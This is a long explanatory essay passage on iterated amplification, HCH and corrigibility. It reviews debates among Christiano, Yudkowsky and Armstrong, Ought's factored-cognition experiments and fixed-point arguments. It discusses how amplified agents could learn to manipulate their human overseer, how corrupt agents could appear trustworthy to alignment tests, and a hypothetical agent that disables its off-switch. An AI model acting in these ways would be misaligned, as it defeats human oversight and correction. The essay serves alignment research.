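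Researchers have since made parts of corrigibility precise by narrowing the definition. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid proper updates to its goal or to avoid shutdown. This definition is precise enough to use in mathematics, but it covers only part of Christiano's list, since an assistant could satisfy it and still choose a misleading page about buses. According to the paper, earlier work had not specified any goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. The paper gives a way to convert nearly any goal into a corrigible version without loss of performance. The method uses predictions of the agent's reward, which iterated amplification leaves out in its basic form.

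There is less empirical work. In the introduction to an interview with the researcher Max Harms, Wilbin reports Harms's view that essentially no one has used benchmarks, training runs or papers to test AI systems whose only goal is corrigibility.

The evidence so far seems to support Christiano on off-switches and plain lies, and Armstrong on summaries, advice and long-range plans. This is a problem for iterated amplification in particular, because each round moves more of the work from the first kind of case to the second.

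### Good people at the controls of a machine

Suppose that every copy of A is in fact corrigible, or even has exactly H's values. Does it follow that the group does?

Yudkowsky answered by inverting an argument from the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined someone who speaks only English sitting in a room and following written instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. The replies make sense to Chinese speakers, but the person in the room understands none of them. Searle argued from this that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common response is that the room as a whole could understand Chinese even if the person doesn't, since a whole can have properties that its parts lack.

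Yudkowsky applied the same point to good values. If a system can understand Chinese when nobody in it does, it can also do harm when everybody in it is good. He argued that the person in the room can't express their own taste in restaurant orders. They may love dumplings and hate soup, but they are following written instructions to copy one squiggle when they see another, and they can't tell which squiggle orders the soup.

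When Yudkowsky pressed Christiano on what a large group of small aligned agents would look like in practice, Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass one another the phone numbers of other agents, without any of them knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Even if good and moral people run such a bureaucracy, each operating one element of a computing machine, and may write a different symbol from the one the rules call for whenever their conscience tells them to, they still can't steer the machine. Agents can apply their values only to what they understand, and these people don't know which symbols serve good purposes and which serve bad ones.

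Armstrong had noticed a similar problem with what a single sub-agent needs to know. Whether an action is acceptable often depends on circumstances far outside the task. Killing a pigeon matters little in a city with too many of them, but it matters a great deal if the bird is the last male passenger pigeon. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* he concludes that a sub-agent could be sure of acting well only if it had either the full context of its role or a complete specification of every trade-off it might meet. Giving every sub-agent the full context would defeat the purpose of splitting up the work, and writing a complete specification for any complicated task would amount to solving the whole alignment problem.

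The Chinese Room argument refutes the general claim that any system of aligned parts is aligned. It doesn't show that a particular system is misaligned, and Yudkowsky didn't say that it did. He asked for a narrower assumption that is true and could justify believing that the group is aligned.

Christiano said he had never relied on the general claim, and that his argument isn't "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thinks misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures and doesn't simply appear when parts are combined. These pressures are processes inside the system that search for or select whatever scores highest on something other than what H wants. His plan was to build weak agents that do no such optimisation internally, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without adding any, and repeat.

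This argument is better than the one Yudkowsky attacked because it gives a cause that one can look for. It depends on three conditions. First, the starting agents must be free of harmful optimisation, which is plausible if they closely imitate a decent person on small tasks. Second, training must not create harmful optimisation in the new agent, even though that agent may reach its answers by a method nobody has seen. Third, a group must be able to become much more capable without relying on a search for whatever scores well.

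That last condition is the most doubtful. Search is one of the best methods known for getting strong results out of weak judgement, as AlphaGo Zero showed. In the prize discussion, Christiano said that one could run an exhaustive search inside the amplification step, which would make amplification structurally identical to reinforcement learning. The difficult problem, he said, was how to do this without introducing malign optimisation. One participant suggested using only search strategies that people can explain and limiting how far the search goes, so that the group would find worse solutions but stay corrigible. Another worried that such a system would lose out to AI built without these restrictions.

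Christiano agreed that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimisation, in which case "we're back to square one". He thought the underlying disagreement was about how far people can break cognitive work into parts, and he hoped that tests on simple tasks would settle it. (Yudkowsky's preferred examples were inventions that no single sub-agent could understand.)

An amplified system has one advantage over the man in the room, which is that people can read the questions and answers that make up its intermediate steps, at least before distillation. A commenter who had been working on these ideas thought that if such a system became powerful, researchers could inspect it to see how problems arose, and perhaps isolate the moral questions for especially thorough testing. But people could read every message without understanding the whole system, just as those who pass notes in the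 bureaucracy can read each note without understanding the whole.

### A group that can run any program

A commenter on the prize thread argued that the groups in question can probably act as a general computing machine. If they never could, the Chinese Room would be a poor guide to amplification.

The comment concerned meta-execution, a version of amplification designed for security. Some inputs, such as a very persuasive text, might corrupt whoever reads them, so no sub-agent sees a whole input. Each one works with a small fragment and with pointers, which stand for material it hasn't read. It can pass these pointers to other sub-agents. The commenter showed how such a group could run any program. One pointer stands for a long tape of symbols and another for the current position on the tape. A sub-agent looks up the symbol at that position, applies a rule such as "if you see a 1, write a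 0 and move left", and passes the updated pointers on. No one would have a moral objection to any of these steps, which are the operations of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

An input that describes a harmful program could then lead the group to carry it out. The commenter noted that not every agent built in a framework with this ability will have it. But systems tend to acquire it by accident. In return-oriented programming, for example, an attacker strings together fragments of code that an ordinary program already contains, and these fragments are often enough to compute anything. Any group flexible enough to answer general questions may be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. The commenter also credited William Saunders with the point that showing each sub-agent less makes it harder to corrupt, but may also make it harder for the group to notice a malicious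 input.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a limit on any attempt to rule this out by examining the group in advance. If an attacker has modified an agent in an arbitrary way, no procedure can decide in every case whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on the halting problem, Alan Turing's discovery that no general method can tell whether a given program will eventually stop. For any program M, one can build an agent that behaves perfectly while it runs M in the background, and that disables its off-switch if M ever stops. A procedure that could always tell whether such an agent will misbehave could also tell whether M will stop, and so would solve the halting problem.

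The theorem rules out only a checker that works for every agent over unlimited time. People might still be able to verify a particular agent, and the same paper shows that checking becomes feasible over a limited period. For amplification, the theorem means that designers can't let a group run anything at all and rely on inspection to catch the bad cases.

A defender of amplification could answer that sub-agents would have to *choose* to run the harmful program. Sensible people don't follow pages of unexplained instructions from a stranger, so their copies wouldn't either. They could refuse any step whose purpose they didn't understand. This rule would stop the Turing machine, but also every useful computation whose purpose isn't visible from a single small step, which may be most of them. The same trade-off between safety and capability arose with search.

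### When H stops at the first good plan

Armstrong's best-known example involves no attacker, and everyone in it acts reasonably. H wants a plan for an interim goal and asks several copies of A[n], each with different information or a different random starting point. H stops the other copies as soon as H sees a plan they like. Distillation then trains A[n+1] to imitate this process.

The new agent learns to produce whatever H accepts fastest, and a plan can win H's acceptance by being good or by being persuasive. Armstrong suggests in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that a few more rounds of this would produce agents that are extremely good at manipulating H, and that by then H couldn't fix the problem because H's tools would be corrupted too.

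A small calculation shows how fast this could go. The numbers are invented. Suppose that 10 per cent of A[n]'s plans are unsound but attractive and the rest are sound, and that H accepts 60 per cent of the attractive plans and 30 per cent of the sound ones, which can be dull. If the new agent reproduces exactly the mix of plans that H accepted, each round multiplies the odds of an unsound plan by the ratio of the two acceptance rates:

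$$\text{odds}_{n+1} \;=\; \frac{0.6}{0.3}\times \text{odds}_n \;=\; 2 \times \text{odds}_n$$

The odds of an unsound plan start at 1 to 9 and double each round, reaching 16 to 9 after four rounds, so A[n+4] proposes unsound plans 64 per cent of the time. This increase does not show up in the training loss, because distillation worked perfectly in every round, and it happened without any agent trying to deceive anyone.

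The same formula also shows that selection helps when H accepts sound plans more often than unsound ones. The ratio is then below one, and the unsound plans die out. H probably does so for plans that H can evaluate. But iterated amplification is meant for plans that H can't evaluate alone, and there H relies on summaries and predictions from copies of the same agent. Armstrong thinks these copies could push H towards nearly any decision through their choice of phrasing, even if everything they said was true. A bias that all the copies share would have the same effect, even if they didn't conspire.

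Having H watch for manipulation would not help much either. If H rejects any agent that looks corrupted, the process selects for agents that look uncorrupted, and Armstrong expects that a corrupt agent may find it easier than an honest one to appear "more saintly than the saints". He makes the same point about any imperfect formal test of alignment.

Yudkowsky described a more extreme version, in which a group is so large that it in effect runs a powerful search for whatever wins its own members' approval. If the members show approval by writing down large numbers, he would expect the search to find ways of getting them to write large numbers, because people are not secure against manipulation.

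The example fits Christiano's diagnosis well, since the harm comes from an identifiable pressure, H's habit of stopping early. H could remove that pressure by letting every copy finish and then combining the plans, or by picking one at random and checking it. Armstrong says that examples of this kind could easily be patched. He worries because he thought of them after only a short while and would probably find more if he thought for longer, and because he considers patching holes until nobody can find another a disastrous way to make something safe. Random choice also gives up most of the benefit of asking several copies, which came from taking the best plan. Any rule for taking the best plan would, in this scheme, rely on H to judge which is best.

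### Ought's experiments with work in small pieces

Christiano had asked for experiments, and Ought, a research organisation that worked with him on these questions, ran some with people in place of AI. Ought's *Factored Cognition* takes its title from the organisation's term for dividing thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks for workers who don't know the overall problem.

These experiments mostly tested whether such groups can do the work, and nobody measured whether the participants' values survived. They are relevant to the Chinese Room because they show what people notice and miss when they see only part of the work.

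From September to November 2018, Ought ran a game called Relay to see which strategies people would develop if they didn't have to arrange their work as a tree of questions and answers (Ought, 2018). The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and programming. A player worked for ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code so far to someone who had never seen the problem. The website checked the final answers automatically, so Relay had an external measure of success, which amplification lacks.

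In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans report that 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. On one problem, 41 players took turns and made substantial progress, but none found the line of code that set the first digit of a number wrongly. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and a ten-minute turn was too short for that. One player later recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. Turns went best when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

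The result of four out of 40 is weaker evidence than it looks. Forty-eight hours over 40 problems is 72 minutes each, and the organisers thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. The players were also new to this way of working and might have improved. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that Relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone, and they said they had not made a rigorous comparison. Goldhaber later wrote that the experiment hadn't been particularly informative about the larger question.

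After studying how people could produce answers in pieces, Ought studied how they could judge them that way. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports an experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. A claim passed only if every step in its argument passed.

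The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With two-level arguments, the procedure accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 per cent. But Ought chose the settings for combining the judgements afterwards, to get the best result from the same data. These settings included whether to use the lowest or the median estimate for each step, and where to set the pass mark. With two other reasonable settings, accuracy fell to 59 and 55 per cent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read, giving most steps an average estimate above 50 per cent even when the claim was false. Ought also could not show that two-level arguments did better than one-level ones, which is the comparison that matters most for repeated amplification.

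In one setting, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had reached the world despite a ban in China. The supporting steps established that the film was political, that its reception was politically charged and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Each step looked fine, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the argument connected the excitement to the politics. The second expert knew this but couldn't say so, because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is missing.

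The judges were honest and worked carefully on small pieces, but as a group they accepted something that anyone who had read the whole review would have rejected. This is a small, harmless instance of what Yudkowsky described. An obvious remedy, which Ought had proposed but not yet tried, is to let the critic explain an objection in words. The Chinese Room has no such critic, because nobody in it has read the review.

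Language models have since replaced the isolated workers. In an early test on nested arithmetic, EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, found that mistakes increased with the depth of the problem. The final answer depended on every step being correct, and the individual steps seemed too complex for the model. Today's models are far better at arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence about them. The 2026 failure to detect deception through delegated sub-tasks is harder to dismiss, because delegation helped with other kinds of question, so the models could evidently do the sub-tasks.

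## Where repeated amplification ends and what it cannot reach

A test of delegation shows what a group can do with its current members, whereas iterated amplification repeatedly replaces them with better ones. In 2016, Christiano worked out where this process leads if each new agent imitates the group perfectly.

### Every stage is a computation that uses only H

Start with the empty policy, ∅, which returns nothing whatever one asks it. Amplifying it gives ∅⁺, in which H has assistants who never reply, so ∅⁺ is a computation that uses only H. The next stage, ∅⁺⁺, uses H and ∅⁺. Since ∅⁺ uses only H, one can write out its steps wherever it appears, and again only H remains. The general rule is:

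$$A_0 = \varnothing, \qquad A_{n+1} = \text{Amplify}(H, A_n)$$

If Aₙ uses only H, then substituting its steps into the formula for Aₙ₊₁ shows that Aₙ₊₁ does too. By induction, every stage uses only H.

The description stays short, but the amount of work grows exponentially. If H asks b sub-questions about each question, stage n needs up to

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^{n-1} = \frac{b^n - 1}{b - 1}$$

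separate calls to H. With ten sub-questions and ten stages, that is 1,111,111,111 calls. If each call takes H a day, the total is about three million years of work. Distillation exists to avoid this cost.

The result is partly reassuring about values. H is the only ingredient apart from the question and the rules for passing messages, so an aim that H does not share has few places to come from. But a group that uses only H might also run a Turing machine one symbol at a time, so such an aim is still possible.

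Christiano then claims that "under some simple ergodicity assumptions" the sequence converges to a fixed point, Ω, which is very similar to HCH:

$$\Omega = \text{Amplify}(H, \Omega)$$

Ω can be defined briefly in terms of H, though no computer could run it. No number of amplification rounds can produce a system that does something Ω can't.

He didn't spell out the assumptions. Roughly, a process is ergodic in mathematics if its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it started. His claim holds only if the assumptions exclude sequences that never settle and sequences whose limit depends on the first agent.

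The sequence of agents can fail to settle if H contradicts the copies it consults. Suppose H handles some yes-or-no question by putting the same question to a copy of A and replying the opposite, or "yes" if the copy returns nothing. The successive agents then answer nothing, yes, no, yes, no, and so on. Any system that has a maximum message length and always responds in the same way to the same messages must eventually cycle, because it has only finitely many possible tables of questions and answers. Once a table recurs, the sequence repeats from there. A fixed point is a cycle of length one.

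Random answers alone prevent oscillation only if the sequence starts at exactly ½. If the current agent says "yes" with probability p, the next one says it with probability 1 − p, so from any other starting point the probability alternates between two values. Mixing old and new agents does stop the oscillation. If H consults one of the two latest agents at random, the probabilities of "yes" after a "yes" round and a "no" round are 0.5, 0.75, 0.375, 0.44, 0.59, and so on, approaching ½. The process therefore converges, but to an agent that is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no".

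Mathematicians have a standard condition that rules out both kinds of trouble, which is that the operation should bring any two inputs closer together. *Uniqueness of v*, a lecture note from Tel Aviv University, uses it to show that a planning method has only one solution. Suppose an operation T shrinks every distance by at least a factor λ, which is less than 1, and suppose that v₁ and v₂ are both fixed points. Then

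$$\lVert v_1 - v_2\rVert = \lVert Tv_1 - Tv_2\rVert \le \lambda\,\lVert v_1 - v_2\rVert$$

and this can only be true if the distance is zero. For amplification, the condition would mean that if two versions of A disagree on some share of questions, H's final answers with one and with the other disagree on a smaller share. An H who checks the replies might achieve this, but an H who simply trusts them would not.

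### Fixed points that nobody would want

If the leader H answers every question by asking a copy of A the same question and repeating its reply, then Amplify(H, A) = A for every A, so every policy is a fixed point with zero distillation loss. This includes a wise policy, one that gives the same answer to every question, and one that misleads people whenever it can. We therefore learn very little about whether a policy is good from knowing that another round would not change it.

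With a leader like this, the result depends entirely on the starting point. If the relay starts from ∅, it returns nothing forever, which is useless but harmless. Regensburger's *Theory Fix2* states the general theorem behind this in a form that the proof assistant Isabelle can check. Repeatedly applying a function to "undefined" leads to its *least* fixed point, the one that leaves undefined whatever the function doesn't settle. An amplified system of this kind would contain only answers that H's own work had put there. But the theorem covers only functions that never change an answer when they receive more information, and the contrary H, who says "yes" when given no answer and then takes it back, breaks that rule. Training also begins with a network that gives random answers rather than none, and a relay would preserve those.

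At the other extreme, suppose that H can add two numbers but no more, and someone asks for the sum of eight. H asks one copy for the sum of the first four and another for the sum of the last four, then adds the replies. A copy that has to add four numbers delegates each pair in the same way, and H can add a pair alone. The amplified system gets pairs right in the first round, fours in the second and eights in the third, even if the first agent answers at random, so the starting agent has no influence on the result.

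The same reasoning confirms Gurkenglas's point that H alone determines the answers when every chain of sub-questions ends with H answering unaided. A question has depth 0 if H can answer it alone. Otherwise, its depth is one more than that of its deepest sub-question. Suppose two fixed points agree on every question of depth less than d. On a question of depth d, H asks the same sub-questions, gets the same replies and gives the same answer in both, so they agree there too. This assumes that H always responds in the same way to the same information. The answer to a question of depth d is then final after d + 1 rounds, but it can still be wrong. If H makes a mistake when carrying the one, the unique fixed point contains that mistake.

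Soon after Christiano reposted his definition of HCH in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), commenters raised the problem of multiple fixed points. One of them, cousin_it, suggested that HCH might contain a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same text. This H isn't lazy and may intend to work on the question, but once the text is in the system, it reproduces itself just as the relay's answers do. In another of cousin_it's examples, HCH becomes irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. He asked whether an approximation to HCH would lead to the right fixed point.

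Christiano agreed that specifying H determines HCH only if the chains of questions end. Otherwise, there is a whole class of solutions. He wrote that if one of them is bad, someone has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer". This qualifies his 2016 claim, because whether Ω is unique depends on what H asks.

For values, the exact limit may matter less than which properties of the replies H reads carry over into the answer H writes. Honesty might spread through the system if a person who gets honest replies tends to write an honest answer. Cousin_it's persuasive text would spread the same way.

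In the same discussion, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion could ever stop if each Hugh (Christiano's name for the human) responds just like the one above him. Another user, Vaniver, answered that some strategies do fail, such as passing every question on unmodified, which creates an infinite tower that never does any work. A better Hugh answers what he can and splits only what is too complicated for him. He might also pass along a record of how the question has already been divided, so that someone lower down can notice that A depends on B, which depends on C, which depends on A. Kennaway concluded that Hugh must ask only questions that are in some definite sense smaller than his own, and complained that the machine would then only give the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, but faster. This is the same limit as Yudkowsky's ceiling, but the complaint is weaker if Hugh would need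 three million years to reach the answer unaided.

A limit on the total number of calls forces the chains to end. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, each person may call on further people up to an overall limit of n calls, and HCH is the case with no limit. But the limit doesn't ensure that the last person called gets an easy question. The relay would use every call to pass the question down, and the last person would have to answer the original question alone.

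The prediction algorithm behind any real system sets a second limit on its capability. Christiano defines a buildable version of HCH for a given prediction algorithm P, as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting that same system. This version can't be more capable than P, and he suspects it is less capable. He also sees a tension between capability and values, because the more guarded the human is about what to believe and pass on, the more likely the system is to reflect the human's interests, but the less it can do. He leaves open whether a prudent human could have both.

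### Reachability and obstructions

Ω describes what infinitely many perfect rounds would produce. Christiano introduced the idea of *reachability* to ask what a sequence of agents that people can build might achieve. It applies to a class of policies that can be run efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can compute. A policy C in this class is reachable from A if a chain of one or more steps leads from A to C, where each policy after A is no better than the amplification of the one before. The chain allows for some loss at every step, because the network that imitates an amplified system may be worse than the system itself.

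An *obstruction* divides the class into two parts, 𝓛 and 𝓗, such that amplification cannot make any policy in 𝓛 as good as any policy in 𝓗. If some policy is not reachable from A, then an obstruction exists, with A and everything reachable from it in 𝓛 and the rest in 𝓗. If amplifying a policy in 𝓛 could match one in 𝓗, the policy in 𝓗 would be reachable from A and so would belong in 𝓛. Christiano wanted research to pair a procedure that reaches many policies with an obstruction proving that it can reach no more.

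Commenters found two difficulties with the definitions. A worse policy may amplify better than a better one, so knowing that a good chain exists isn't enough to determine which policy to train next. The comparison between policies also depends on what "we" would be happy with, and people may have no idea how to judge the policies in 𝓗. Christiano hoped that finding an obstruction would lead people to ask whether they could sensibly define good behaviour for the policies beyond it.

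His worked example is a person whose brain stores a random function f. Someone reads the person a string of zeros and ones, one digit per second, and the person then replies with the value of f for that string, a single 0 or 1. The only way to learn the reply to a string is to read the string to the person. Suppose one amplification step lasts N seconds (86,400 if it lasts a day). Let 𝓛 contain every policy that could be run with a device that gives f for strings of up to N digits.

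Amplifying a policy in 𝓛 produces another policy in 𝓛. By assumption, the device can replace the original policy. It can also replace the person, who hears at most N digits in the time available. The same is true of each later round. But no policy in 𝓛 can compute f for a string of N + 1 digits except by guessing. Extra copies don't help, because each has the same N seconds. A longer day would raise this limit but not remove it.

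The example depends on f having no structure. If the person instead replies 1 when the string contains an odd number of ones, two copies can each take half of the string and a third can combine their replies, so repeated amplification can handle a string of any length. Whether it can handle a given function depends on whether short-lived people can work out how the answer for the whole string follows from its parts.

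Christiano thought the importance of such an obstruction depends on what the function encodes. If it encodes only random digits, any other random digits would work as well. The worst case, in his view, is a function that encodes information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a policy without that information may lose to competitors that have it.

The remaining possibility is that f encodes something about the person's values, such as which of two long descriptions of a life they would prefer after taking in the whole of both. A group of people who each read one chapter can reconstruct this preference if it is the sum of separate judgements about health, work and friends, but not if it depends on how the parts of each life relate to one another. In the second case, value preservation would fail for lack of time, even though no one's aims had changed.

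Christiano accepts that such an obstruction may exist, since learning what someone values could require long reflection or even neuroscience, but he doesn't consider it important. An agent with only a basic understanding of people could still know that they want nothing terrible to happen, want to stay in control, and don't want their agent to fall behind its competitors. It could act on that until it learned more. At worst, it would have to be very cautious or risk doing terrible things in the short term. A commenter objected that failing to understand "nothing terrible" could be catastrophic by itself, since computers think so quickly that people's formal control may not help. Christiano's response makes the argument for iterated amplification depend on the corrigibility that he and Armstrong disagreed about.

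### Relativity and optimisation in one-day shifts

Real tasks lack the clean structure of the random function, and the argument about them has centred on two examples. Christiano proposed the first as a challenge to his own method. A group has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, but each member lives for only one day and none has seen calculus before. The natural approach requires at least one person to understand the theory, but it may be impossible to teach it to such a person in a day. If so, the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who would somehow write correct sentences about a subject that none of them understands. Christiano wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem".

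By 2018 Christiano was fairly hopeful about how much repeated amplification could achieve. Cousin_it asked him for the hardest problem he thought a group could solve with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day each. Christiano answered that going from no calculus to general relativity was roughly the right difficulty, at least if people could pass on pointers to material they hadn't read. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it pointed out that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels of the tree. The discussion doesn't answer this question, though it is the right one to ask. A group of this size has over a billion person-days, so it would be unlikely to fail from a shortage of labour, but it is unclear whether the work can be usefully divided.

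Yudkowsky's example was Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. Training usually adjusts a network's parameters by following the slope of its error. The Hessian is a table that describes how the slope itself changes, with an entry for every pair of parameters, so a network with a million parameters would need a million million entries. Hessian-free optimisation never writes out this table. It works out only what the table does to one direction v at a time, for instance by comparing the slope at two nearby points:

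$$\nabla^2 L(\theta)\,v \;\approx\; \frac{\nabla L(\theta + \varepsilon v) - \nabla L(\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here L is the error, θ the parameters, ∇L the slope and ε a small number. Yudkowsky imagined a group of bright people who start the day knowing arithmetic and can get as far as algebra by evening. He asked how they could *invent* this method, which he chose because it has no simple everyday analogy. Second derivatives resemble acceleration, but he knew of no analogy that would explain the whole method well enough to use it in a design. Even if one existed, someone without calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

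He thought the group could succeed only if its members acted as a Chinese Room Bureaucracy, running an intelligent program they didn't understand, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computing machine. He therefore predicted that the group would either fail or succeed in a way its members' values couldn't influence.

Christiano expected real groups to manage tasks that seemed harder to him than this one. But inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he couldn't test the example itself.

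The formula shows why both positions can seem reasonable. Once someone has written it down, the work divides easily into two slopes, a subtraction and a division. But none of these steps suggests how anyone would have thought of the formula. In relativity, too, deriving the consequences of Einstein's assumptions looks much easier to divide up than arriving at them.

Sudden insight is a purer case of this difficulty. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* discusses a puzzle that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan solved. On a street of between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1, the numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. A large group could solve this by having each person check one street length, and would find house 204 on a street of 288. Ramanujan replied at once with a continued fraction, a kind of nested formula, that solved all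 puzzles of this kind. Checking streets one by one would never produce that formula. A group might reproduce his reasoning by working out how his mind arrived at it, but this could take vastly more effort than the reasoning itself.

Hubinger argues that amplification will lose out to other kinds of AI if the tasks we care about need flashes of insight that trees of people can't replicate. If people can always break tasks they can't solve into easier ones, it should be competitive. He adds that this needs to be true only of the trained people who provide the data. That is a fair point against examples that deliberately begin with someone ignorant, since a real project would hire people who know calculus. But some subject would still lie just beyond what they could learn in a day, and Christiano considered concepts slightly too complicated for any one copy to be the most interesting obstruction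 to study.

Language models make the form of these thought experiments easy to set up. Each copy of a model can start from the same state, process a fixed amount of text, and keep nothing except the notes it passes on. A tree with four levels and ten questions per copy needs only 1,111 calls. Finding a model that lacks the relevant knowledge is much harder, since current models were trained on many textbooks on relativity.

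Some developers have tried to get around this by training models only on old texts. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, from material published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* proposes testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, including Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. It also repeats Demis Hassabis's question of whether a model trained up to 1911 could discover general relativity independently. Talkie can't be used to test this, because its cutoff falls 15 years after Einstein's discovery. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, information about the Second World War and the United Nations also got into the training data despite filtering, for instance in prefaces that publishers had added to later editions.

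*GPT-1905* describes a smaller model, with 3.29 billion parameters, trained on texts that stop just before Einstein's papers on special relativity. This is closer to what Hassabis had in mind, but its training texts may include plenty of calculus. To build Christiano's H, one would have to filter texts by subject instead of date.

Early results for discovery are negative. Berecki's Croatian article *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* reports that, in a project called Machina Mirabilis, AI systems limited to early twentieth-century knowledge tried and failed to discover relativity and quantum physics. This is weak evidence about amplification, because discovering a theory is harder than writing a textbook about it, and the failure of such systems doesn't show what a well-organised tree of copies could do.

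Two other approaches hide the answers without restricting the training data. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical vocabulary and asks models to reconstruct the solutions, though a model might still recognise the idea. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, tests AI systems in invented universes, where remembering real physics shouldn't help. This looks like the best basis for testing the disagreement. Researchers could make the rules too complicated for one copy to learn within its limit, then compare a tree of short-lived copies with a single copy that has the same total time. They would still need a separate test for Yudkowsky's other claim, that the copies wouldn't understand what their group was doing well enough to steer it.

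### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues avoided such doubts in their experiments by using problems that computer scientists already know how to split. In each of the five tasks, the agent received a large set of facts and had to answer questions about them.

| Task | How H splits a question | Queries put to H |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a permutation many times | Halve the number of applications | 7,000 |
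| Find the value of a variable defined by other variables | Look up its definition, then ask for the values it depends on | 6,000 |
| Find the label that a connected group of points shares | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Ask for the first step of the path, then for the distance that remains | 24,000 |
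| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0 and with 1, then add the two sums | 10,000 |

A permutation σ moves each of 64 items to a new place, and a typical question is where item x ends up after 13 moves. Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, H asks the agent where x is after six moves, uses the answer to ask about the next six, and looks up the last move itself. The question about six moves breaks down in the same way into two questions about three moves, which H can answer by looking up single moves. H makes these lookups in the data without the agent and gets the correct answer each time, so every chain of questions ends in true facts.

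A second network learned from transcripts of H's work and then produced the agent's training examples, so that H needed to be queried less often. This network sent its sub-questions to a version of the agent whose parameters were averaged over about 1,000 training batches, and early trials suggested that this made learning more stable. The averaging is similar to the mixing that stopped the contrary H from oscillating.

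The tasks grew from about 8 items to 64. Christiano and colleagues used a purely internal measure to decide when to make them harder, which was whether the agent predicted at least 85 per cent of the amplified system's answers correctly. They didn't count the question marks that H returned when sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive, because an agent can easily learn to predict a question mark without learning the task. If they had counted these, an agent and an amplified system that both answered "?" to everything would have agreed perfectly.

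The distance-finding task is the most interesting of the five because its questions don't all get smaller. To find the first step on the path from x to y, H begins by asking the agent the same question. H then gets a second candidate, because if it only repeated the agent's reply, every answer would be a fixed point. Half the time it gets this candidate by asking again, and half the time by picking a random neighbour of x. H checks that both candidates are neighbours of x and keeps the one closer to y.

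A simplified calculation shows how much this changes. Suppose that x has two neighbours, only one of which lies on a shortest path, that the agent always names one of them, and that H compares their distances correctly. If the agent names the right neighbour with probability p, the amplified system fails only when both candidates are wrong:

$$p' = 1 - (1-p)\left(\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{p}{2}\right)$$

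An agent that is always wrong becomes right 25 per cent of the time after one round, then 53, 77 and 92 per cent. The only fixed point is p = 1, where the agent is always right. The random neighbour supplies candidates that the agent would never have suggested, and the comparison discards the worse one. So chains of ever-smaller questions are sufficient for a unique answer but not necessary. The comparison still requires correct information about which candidate is closer, which here comes from the network's actual links.

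The amplified agent learned almost as quickly as the one trained on true answers when tested on new questions, a third of them at the largest size. Training on true answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 queries to H per task, because learning to split a question is much simpler than learning to answer it. Christiano and colleagues expected this advantage to carry over to realistic tasks, though with many more queries.

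The success shows that training can find the right fixed point without anyone giving it the final answers, provided that the tasks are split correctly and the basic facts are true. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments do not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. The tasks also contained nothing for H to value. If the program had wrongly counted certain links in the network twice, the agent would have learned the distorted distances just as accurately, and its progress measured against the 85 per cent threshold would have been the same. Christiano and colleagues could have detected the error only because they had the true distances for comparison.

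A test of values would need an H with preferences that are not simply right or wrong, such as which risks a city should accept in a transport plan. Researchers would have to check whether the final agent applied those preferences to plans H had never seen. They would also need a way to learn what H really thought of those plans without the agent's help.

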